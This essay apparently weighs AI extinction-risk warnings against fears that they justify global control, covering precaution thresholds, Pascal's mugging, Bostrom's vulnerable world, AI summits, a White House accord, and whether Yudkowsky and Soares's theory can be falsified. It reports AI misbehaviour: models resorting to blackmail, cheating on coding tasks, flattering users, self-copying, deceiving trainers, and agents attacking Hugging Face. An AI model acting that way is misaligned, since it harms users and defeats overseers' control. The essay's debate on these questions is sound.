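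In 1942, physicists could describe how an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even though no bomb existed yet and anyone could have called the danger fictional. Nitrogen nuclei in the heated air would have to fuse and release energy faster than the air lost it as radiation, so the physicists could compare the two rates. Three of them wrote up the comparison in 1946. They deliberately assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, and the losses still exceeded the gains. In 1979, two other scientists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains.

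This is a strong precedent for investigating an imagined catastrophe before dismissing it, but a weak one for banning anything, since the physicists went on to build the bomb. The danger in the AI warnings is also much less well specified, because nobody has a pair of quantities that would show how close a given machine is to escaping control.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) draws on cases where people ignored a warning to argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests something like the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude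 upper limit on acceptable risk. He was criticizing an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. Because missing a real danger would do so much more harm than heeding a false alarm, he thinks that people who want to set the danger aside need much stronger evidence than those who warn of it.

Price borrows an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms put up with many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The emergency room is a good example, but it supports less than Price wants. Doctors tolerate false alarms there because the next step is a blood test. If the next step were open-heart surgery, they would want a lot more evidence first. So weaker evidence is enough to justify studying AI's dangers and testing models, but a worldwide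 ban needs stronger evidence. The aviation figure is also incomplete, because it is a risk per flight and Price doesn't say whether the equivalent for AI is a model, a year or a century.

### How small a probability is enough

The cost of the response can go into the sum directly. Call the probability of the catastrophe p, the loss it would cause L, the fraction of the risk that some measure removes r, and the cost of the measure C. On average the measure prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it pays when

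p > C / (rL).

Put the loss at 8 billion lives worth $1 million each, or $8 × 10^15, and leave out future generations. The threshold then depends on the price and the effectiveness of the measure:

| Cost of the measure | Fraction of the risk it removes | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | one tenth | 1.25 in a million |
| $1 trillion | one tenth | 1 in 800 |
| $10 trillion | one tenth | 1 in 80 |
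| $1 billion | one millionth | 1 in 8 |

A billion dollars' worth of safety research is therefore easy to justify if it works at all. Most people who think about AI for a living would put the probability of extinction well above one in a million, and so do some of the sceptics. Hanania multiplies his 12% by the chances that a solution exists and that politics would allow it, gets 4%, and says that people should work on the problem. He objects to lobbying for government control because he expects AI to be enormously beneficial and fears that a scare could delay it indefinitely, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. This objection is about C. If p is 4% and the controls would remove a tenth of the risk, they fail the test only if they cost more than $32 trillion, a bit over a quarter of what the world produces in a year. Losing most of the benefits of AI could easily cost that much, so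 his position is consistent, but it depends on how much particular controls would cost.

The threshold of 1.25 in a million should also worry AI safety advocates, because it is so low that invented threats can exceed it. Vinding (2023), in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens*, asks whether anyone is entitled to be more than 99.99% confident that there are no advanced aliens on or around the Earth, and raises doubts about the usual grounds for such confidence. Being only 99.99% confident leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that they are there, which is 80 times the threshold. If such aliens were hostile, and a billion dollars could reduce the danger by a tenth, governments ought to spend the money.

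It is also surprisingly hard to show by argument that a probability is below one in a million. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains why, using the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Suppose a careful calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The true figure is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated one. Experts do make such mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

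### Pascal's mugging

Someone who wanted a new world regulator could exploit this by inventing a danger with a large enough L and challenging everyone else to prove it less likely than one in a million. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that you should act as if God exists because the possible reward is so great. An unarmed mugger threatens to cause astronomical harm unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying, and if you simply multiply the probability by the harm, you will hand it over. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces the puzzle to Yudkowsky in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009, and applies it to an AI built to maximise paperclips. A stranger threatens to wipe out paperclips throughout an infinite universe, and a one-in-a-trillion chance that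 he means it is enough to make the machine give in.

Critics still invoke Pascal's wager against people who warn of AI extinction risk. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Cory Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

The usual reply is that nobody is asking anyone to act on a tiny probability. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) is wary of calling the risk "nonzero", because readers take that to mean very small. He puts it at roughly 10% over the next hundred years, which is 80,000 times the threshold for the billion-dollar measure. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely, and that isn't Pascal's mugging. I think the reply works for anyone who accepts a figure around that size.

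 The figure itself is a judgement, though, and a critic who puts the risk at one in a billion will still feel mugged.

For cases where the probability really is small, Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, proposes some checks. Kent is a physicist who criticised the safety assessments for particle colliders in 2000. He pointed out that a bound of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth still allows about 100,000 expected deaths, and met a lot of resistance from colleagues. But he doesn't think we should act on every such calculation. He wants a confident lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses with an equal or higher expected impact. An invented alien fleet fails the first check, because nobody can give a confident lower bound on its probability. The search also turns up many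 rival inventions, some of which call for opposite measures. One fleet might attack unless we keep radio silence, and another unless we send a greeting.

Kent's own paper shows how tempting the multiplication is. He argues that undiscovered physics might make computers far more powerful, gives this a 1% chance of mattering in the medium term, and recommends a larger research effort in his field. He adds that a probability a thousand times lower would still justify the effort, unless Pascal's mugging requires a very large discount.

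Another way out is to stop ranking choices by expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, one option might save one person for certain, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. The gamble saves a thousand people on average, so anyone who maximises expected value must take it. But the first option gives a better chance of saving at least one person, and only the gamble could save more. Neither dominates, so a reasonable person may choose either, and may also refuse to pay the mugger. The rule therefore allows governments to ignore the mugger but doesn't require them to.

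### Easy nukes and black balls

Bostrom's 2019 paper comes closest to what the critics describe, because it uses an imaginary technology to argue for global governance and surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom says we haven't drawn one yet because we have been lucky.

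Bostrom's main example begins with Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and each person he told could reveal the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, students would try to guess why, and foreign scientists would discover the method anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities were destroyed, governments would confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and perhaps execute offenders on the spot.

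Bostrom generalises it into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual who plans an atrocity, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom thinks that a general defence would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to watch. He estimates that it would cost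 $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output.

An imagined case like this can refute a general claim. Anyone who believes that a free society could cope with every possible invention has to say how it would cope with easy nukes. Real nuclear bombs are hard to make because of the physics of uranium and plutonium, which owes nothing to legislation. Bostrom also fairly points out that a dangerous discovery could spread in days, while treaties take years. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

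The easy nukes story can't show that the urn contains a black ball, or that AI is one. Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom writes that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and a story about glass and batteries doesn't give us that probability. Critics often miss this condition, as one commenter complained in a forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. The story isn't a manufactured alarm, because Bostrom tells his readers that easy nukes are impossible. A politician who cited it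 as evidence that some real technology was about to destroy us would be exaggerating.

Bostrom leaves the dangers of such a system almost entirely to his closing discussion, and he offers no overall judgement on whether the world should build one. He accepts that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so it belongs in C. Suppose that a system of global surveillance would halve the risk of extinction, but had a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction. The expected harm from tyranny would be a tenth of L, so the system would do more good than harm only if the risk of extinction were above 20%. A larger L wouldn't lower that threshold, because it would increase the expected harm and the expected benefit in the same proportion.

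## How warnings lead to international conferences, and what the conferences decided

The critics' fourth premise is that warnings about AI serve to justify international conferences and new powers. Advocates openly want international rules, so a good test of the premise is what governments have done. Since 2023, governments have held four AI summits, set up a UN scientific panel, agreed on a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents, and collected promises from six companies.

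### From a warning to emergency measures

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how alarm gives governments more power. They call the process securitization, which means getting people to accept an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. It begins when someone with standing, such as a minister or an eminent scientist, declares that something people value will perish unless they act at once. If the audience whose support the speaker needs accepts this, the government can do things that voters and courts would ordinarily resist. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, George W. Bush described terrorism as a threat to the American way of life, Congress agreed, and within seven weeks he signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's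 surveillance powers.

The theory appeals to people who suspect a manufactured alarm, because it holds that speakers and audiences together make something a security issue, whether or not the threat is real. It therefore can't show that a threat is invented, since an army massing on the border would set off the same sequence as a hoax.

Officials have certainly presented AI as an existential risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the Statement on AI Risk to the UN General Assembly in September 2023, four months after its release. At Davos in January 2024, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of an "existential threat" from runaway AI development. It is much more doubtful that extraordinary measures followed.

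Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for the answer in the wording of official documents. They gathered policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then slid a window 15 words long through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To measure how strongly two terms belong together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

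NPMI = log[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −log p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain one term, p(y) the share that contain the other, and p(x,y) the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, if "safety" and "health" each occur in 1% of windows, chance predicts that both will occur in 0.01% of them. If both actually occur in 0.1%, ten times as many, the score is one third.

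Guo and Zhang also calculated which terms are most influential, meaning that they have strong links to other well-connected terms.

| Jurisdiction | Term closest to "safety" | Most influential terms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52) | Conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | Robustness (0.38) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24) | Generated content, labelling |

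They conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but regulate different things. European officials certify a product before it is sold, as they would a medical device. American officials manage risks sector by sector. Chinese officials, whose word *anquan* means both safety and security, supervise the output of AI services to maintain social order.

The finding that Americans understand safety as robustness is weaker than it looks, because it may depend on one sentence. "Robustness" occurs in only 15 of the windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". If a 15-word window moves along a text one word at a time, a single use of a word falls in exactly 15 windows. The European result has much more evidence behind it, with "health" in 975 windows and "safety" in 715 of those, though part of the link comes from the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which the AI Act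 repeats many times. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do in practice.

Guo and Zhang's broad picture is still believable, and it counts against the fourth premise. They describe AI as an issue that governments have already securitized, but certifying products, managing risks in banking and labelling synthetic images are ordinary administration. If they are right, officials began to describe AI as a matter of survival and then mostly regulated it in the ways they were used to.

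### The case for suspicion

The American economist Thomas Sowell described a pattern that critics recognise in the AI warnings. Montoya (2023), in *The Vision of the Anointed*, a summary of Sowell's book of that name, lists its four steps:

1. Some people assert a great danger to the whole of society, which the masses don't notice.
2. They call for urgent action to avert a catastrophe.
3. They want government to curtail the dangerous behaviour of the many, on the strength of what a few have concluded.
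4. They dismiss contrary arguments as uninformed, irresponsible or badly motivated.

Coxon's thread fits the first two steps well. It fits the third less well, because most proposals would restrain a handful of very large companies and hardly change what ordinary people do. Some advocates take the fourth step, as do critics who dismiss the warnings as a badly motivated marketing stunt.

The bigger difficulty is that true warnings also follow Sowell's pattern. Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer concerned a danger most people had never thought about, and it led governments to restrict products in millions of homes. Any hidden and serious danger caused by ordinary behaviour will produce the first three steps. Only the fourth step is a fault in itself, but it is a fault in how people argue and is weak evidence about whether they are right. The pattern is most useful as a reason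 to ask who checked a small group's conclusions before they became law for everyone else.

The political scientist Milton Mueller attacks the idea behind the alarm, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". International inspectors who look for enriched uranium know what it is and when a country has got rid of it. If Mueller is right, inspectors looking for a dangerous general intelligence might never be able to say that they had finished, and could extend the search to almost any computer. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping didn't go into a specific definition when they discussed superintelligence in November 2026, according to BigGo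 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Druzin and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they unintentionally supply another part of the case. They argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but they think the size of the possible harm makes up for the lack of agreement.

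The suspicion is most serious when Mueller's objection is combined with this legal argument. States would have a duty to prevent something that nobody can define, on evidence that nobody considers conclusive, and whoever enforced the duty would largely decide its scope. The legal argument also leaves open which precautions states must take, and a ban on AI could itself lead to deaths, for instance by delaying medical research. Druzin and colleagues do discuss cost-benefit analysis, but the right to life can't determine whether to ban AI if people could die either way.

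A regulator could avoid Mueller's problem by using a narrower trigger. Rules can apply to a quantity of computing power or to a particular act, such as breaking into other people's computers, without defining AGI. These triggers have faults. For example, computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But they give courts and voters a standard to hold a regulator to.

### What advocates ask for

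AI safety advocates want different things, which critics often lump together as "global control." The mildest proposal is a meeting where governments talk without giving anything up. The next mildest is a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate research. Such a panel can influence governments, sometimes a great deal, but it can't give orders.

Red lines, which go further, are things that no AI system should do or that nobody should use AI for, whatever the benefit. In March 2024, leading Western and Chinese scientists agreed on a list of them in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The list included AI systems copying themselves without human approval and helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and many organisations asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. How much power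 this would create depends on enforcement. A promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons requires little intrusion, but checking that no laboratory anywhere has built a system that can copy itself would require a lot.

The most demanding proposal is a binding treaty under which inspectors supervise the chips used to train AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants such a treaty. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI made a related proposal, writing that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and restrict their use. Many signatories of the Statement on AI Risk may well support a scientific panel but oppose these proposals.

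### What the summits decided

| Summit | Purpose | What participants signed | Binding? | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No | China joined the declaration but not a separate agreement on testing models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | A statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, and safety pledges by 16 companies | No | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
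| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, wider access and AI in the public interest | A statement by about 60 countries and international bodies | No | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic development and sharing AI's benefits | A declaration by more than 80 countries | No | None of the leading AI powers |

The Bletchley summit comes closest to what the critics describe. The British government called it because of fears about advanced AI, and the signatories of its declaration, including China and the United States, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit produced plans for shared research and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report. Britain also set up a public institute to test models. The fears did lead to new jobs and budgets, but the declaration gave no international body authority over anyone.

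In Seoul, companies made a stronger promise than any government had. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the pledge. Several had published nothing by the Paris summit, which was the deadline.

At the Paris conference, alarm about AI no longer dominated the agenda. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign even a mild statement about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also refused, but its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vincent Ginis, an academic at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote in the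 newspaper De Standaard that the meeting had brought "zero concrete action or consensus". He thought governments had moved from asking how to limit the risks to asking who would control the technology.

Ginis thinks the danger is real, and he was complaining that the Paris conference did nothing about it. Many of the people who had warned of the danger were as disappointed as he was. If the purpose of their warnings had been to bring about conferences, Paris should have pleased them.

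The New Delhi summit continued in the same direction. The United States signed this time, but the declaration listed voluntary projects, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Over the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, partly because later hosts invited more countries, while references to catastrophe dwindled. Anyone trying to use fear to create a world regulator would have achieved little by early 2026.

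The United Nations has gone further in building permanent bodies. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel is a global body on AI, as critics feared, but its power is limited to publishing a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Under the resolution that created the panel, the report must not prescribe policy, and military uses are excluded. The resolution also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. American diplomats objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

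### Binding rules that did pass

New powers could also come from laws and treaties, but Druzin and colleagues surveyed the main laws and found that none deals directly with extinction. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from future models, but the governor vetoed it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, is the first legally binding treaty about AI risks, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

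The EU's AI Act is binding and carries large fines. But the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the Statement on AI Risk, so the 2023 warnings can't have been its source. They may have influenced a later addition. While negotiating the final text in 2023, legislators agreed to require the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This requirement is probably the best example of warnings leading to enforceable law, and elected legislators debated it for months.

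Biden's executive order of October 2023 is closer to an emergency measure. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Critics could fairly call this securitization, because a president relied on a wartime statute instead of asking Congress for a new one. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, despite the earlier alarm.

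American limits on selling advanced chips to China have lasted longer, and successive governments have extended them. BigGo Finance notes that the United States tightened them again just before Trump met Xi in November 2026. Washington justifies these controls mainly by the fear that China will gain a military and economic advantage, not by the risk of extinction. That fear has produced more binding government power than the extinction warnings have, often through executive rules that Congress never voted on. People who worry that exaggerated threats lead to unaccountable power have as much reason to examine it as they do Hubinger's 10%.

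### After the alarm of September 2026

The months after Coxon's resignation are a good test of the premise, because extinction warnings had never had so large an audience. Within a week, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. The two leaders then agreed to hold regular talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

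The name of the talks is misleading, because "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general and not machines that outperform the best humans. Trump dislikes the term AI and has his government say "Super Intelligence" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese version calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both announcements say that the countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This is slight evidence against Guo and Zhang's more pessimistic conclusion, that governments which regulate such different things will find it prohibitively difficult to coordinate, since two governments can warn each other about a runaway system without agreeing on what safety means.

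At a November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That resembles a red line. It limits what the two governments may do, but gives neither them nor anyone else new power over citizens or companies.

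In the United States, Trump chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord commits the companies to internal controls on their models, independent audits and oversight by a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it, and he continues to oppose federal legislation.

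The accord included no dates. The companies and the administration settled them on 3 December, and Stan (2026) gives the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

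Extinction warnings weren't the only cause of the accord. Duball traces the latest push for safety to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the controls reflect that, since they are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Critics who say speculative scenarios alone drive the politics leave out the pressure that came from harm that had already happened.

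A critic can answer that voluntary promises are how binding rules begin. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts in the harmful gases, and two years later they agreed on a protocol that did. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the White House accord "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving it legal force. The accord could well become binding, but that wouldn't show that the original warning was a pretext. The ozone rules became stricter as the measurements became more alarming, so anyone judging a later move to binding AI rules would need to consider what governments had learned in between.

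### A treaty with inspectors

The fourth premise is much stronger as a criticism of what some advocates propose. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. Governments would close the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a data centre in defiance of it, the others should be willing to destroy the data centre from the air.

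Such a system is more practical than it may sound. A few companies design the advanced chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Officials could count the chips as they leave the factory, require owners to keep them in registered data centres and send inspectors to check how the chips are used. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

A limit on computing power weakens over time, because programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 180 in five years, so a rule that began with clusters of 100,000 chips would have to cover clusters of about 550 to give the same protection. Yudkowsky foresaw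 this and wrote that the limit should come down over time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares suggest starting with a limit so low that anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024 would need international monitoring.

With a threshold of eight chips, the rules would reach university departments, small businesses and some hobbyists. Sowell's third step fits badly when the rules apply only to a few giant companies, but it fits much better here. Another problem is that the threat of air strikes would impose the treaty on people whose government had never agreed to it. Any assessment of these large new powers should count the harm they could do as well as the danger they are meant to prevent.

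An international inspectorate can be accountable. The International Atomic Energy Agency answers to a board of 35 member governments, and states can refuse to join the treaty behind its inspections or leave it, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. But Yudkowsky thinks the world can't allow that freedom with superintelligence, because a single country that carried on developing it could kill everyone. People who take the warning more literally can leave countries less room to refuse.

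No government has adopted such a treaty, and it could hardly work without the United States. On the day Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails, Trump told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

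## Whether the warnings can be proved wrong

A treaty like the one Yudkowsky wants would have to stay in force until someone showed that superintelligence was safe to build. Critics doubt that anyone could, because they think no observation would count against the warnings. Their objection usually mixes three complaints that need separate answers.

One complaint is that some warnings rule nothing out. "AI could be very dangerous one day" is consistent with every possible future. Other warnings rule out a great deal but can't be tested until it is too late. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will ever live for ten years alongside a superintelligence built with today's methods. Ten such years would refute him, but running the test would risk the extinction he warns about. Critics also complain that people revise their claims whenever they fail. This complaint can't apply to the same claim as the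 first, because a claim that fits every observation never needs revising. Forecasters should revise their claims after a mistake, but they are at fault if they hide the mistake or stay just as confident after it.

Whether a warning can be proved wrong is less clear when it is stated as a probability. Hubinger puts the chance of disaster within a decade above 10%. Someone who said 10% gave a safe decade a probability of 0.9, while a sceptic who ruled out disaster gave it 1. A safe decade would therefore favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is very weak evidence against the forecast. We can check a weather forecaster's 10% forecasts against hundreds of mornings, but Hubinger's forecast covers only one decade.

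### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

In November 2025, Mechanize's founders, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on an untestable theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training gives an AI strange preferences nobody intended, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his co-founders ask what the theory predicts about existing AI systems, and don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. If the theory predicts nothing about existing systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

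Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix. Their six examples include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think alien drives would produce behaviour like this. Mechanize's founders reply that all of it is rare and distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler, for example, was a person. But this reply weakens their charge that the theory can't be proved wrong, because it counts human-looking misbehaviour as evidence against alien drives.

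Barnett and his co-founders have a stronger complaint about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat reassuring evidence. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss an AI's friendliness as weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-founders compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. Anyone could explain away any kindness that way. But the cases differ, because we know from long experience that poisoners are rare, and nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies. If training would produce friendly talk whatever the AI wanted, then friendly talk is about as likely from a dangerous AI as from a safe one, and it should neither reassure nor alarm us. The suspicion therefore needs other support, and in the book that support is largely the analogy with evolution.

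Evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. Mechanize infers that developers get much closer to what they train for than evolution did. One reader replied under a copy of the Mechanize essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers have less control than the comparison suggests, because they adjust all those connections through a simple measure of success, often chosen by guesswork. Both points seem fair, and neither justifies near-certainty.

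The same reader defended the lack of evidence from current models, arguing that there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only in very capable systems. On this view, if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, and today's models can't, we already have reason to worry about later models that can. I think this is right as far as it goes, and it means a theory about superintelligence doesn't have to predict trouble in weak systems. But the theory then needs other support. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere were also reasoning about something nobody had seen, but they could use nuclear physics that other experiments had tested, and nobody has a comparably tested theory of how goals form in a neural network.

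Mechanize's founders also say that Yudkowsky and Soares only explain data after the fact, and that they foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave. Some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AI systems would follow their instructions literally and miss the point. Another reader on the forum disputed this by citing an experiment from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and the program learned to ride in circles. People in the field knew about this problem before Yudkowsky wrote about it, so he can't claim it as a distinctive success.

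The opposite forecast, that powerful AI will turn out well, is no easier to falsify. People who believe it and people who expect AI to go well until a sudden disaster would predict the same events in every year before the disaster. Optimists can make their forecast testable only by also predicting what will happen in the meantime. Barnett and his co-founders do this. They expect a long period in which AI systems are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, so that developers can find and fix each problem, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A run of serious failures that developers couldn't fix would count against their forecast.

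A third reader wished the essay had answered the strongest version of the argument, in which a superintelligence would be dangerous enough even with ordinary, selfish human preferences instead of alien ones. This omission is a real gap. The charge of untestability counts most against Yudkowsky's near-certainty, because anyone who knows in such detail what training does to a mind should be able to make some surprising predictions about today's AI systems. It counts less against someone who puts the risk at 10%, since they claim to know much less.

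### Whether a probability helps

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on the danger gives a warning false precision. They accept forecasting in general but object to governments acting on these forecasts, because a government that restricts people owes them an explanation, and the two can find only three ways to justify a probability.

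Induction starts from past cases, as when an insurer works out a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents, but these cases do not show whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

Deduction starts from a model that everyone trusts, and it works reasonably well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. No such model exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and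 don't address whether people could control such an AI.

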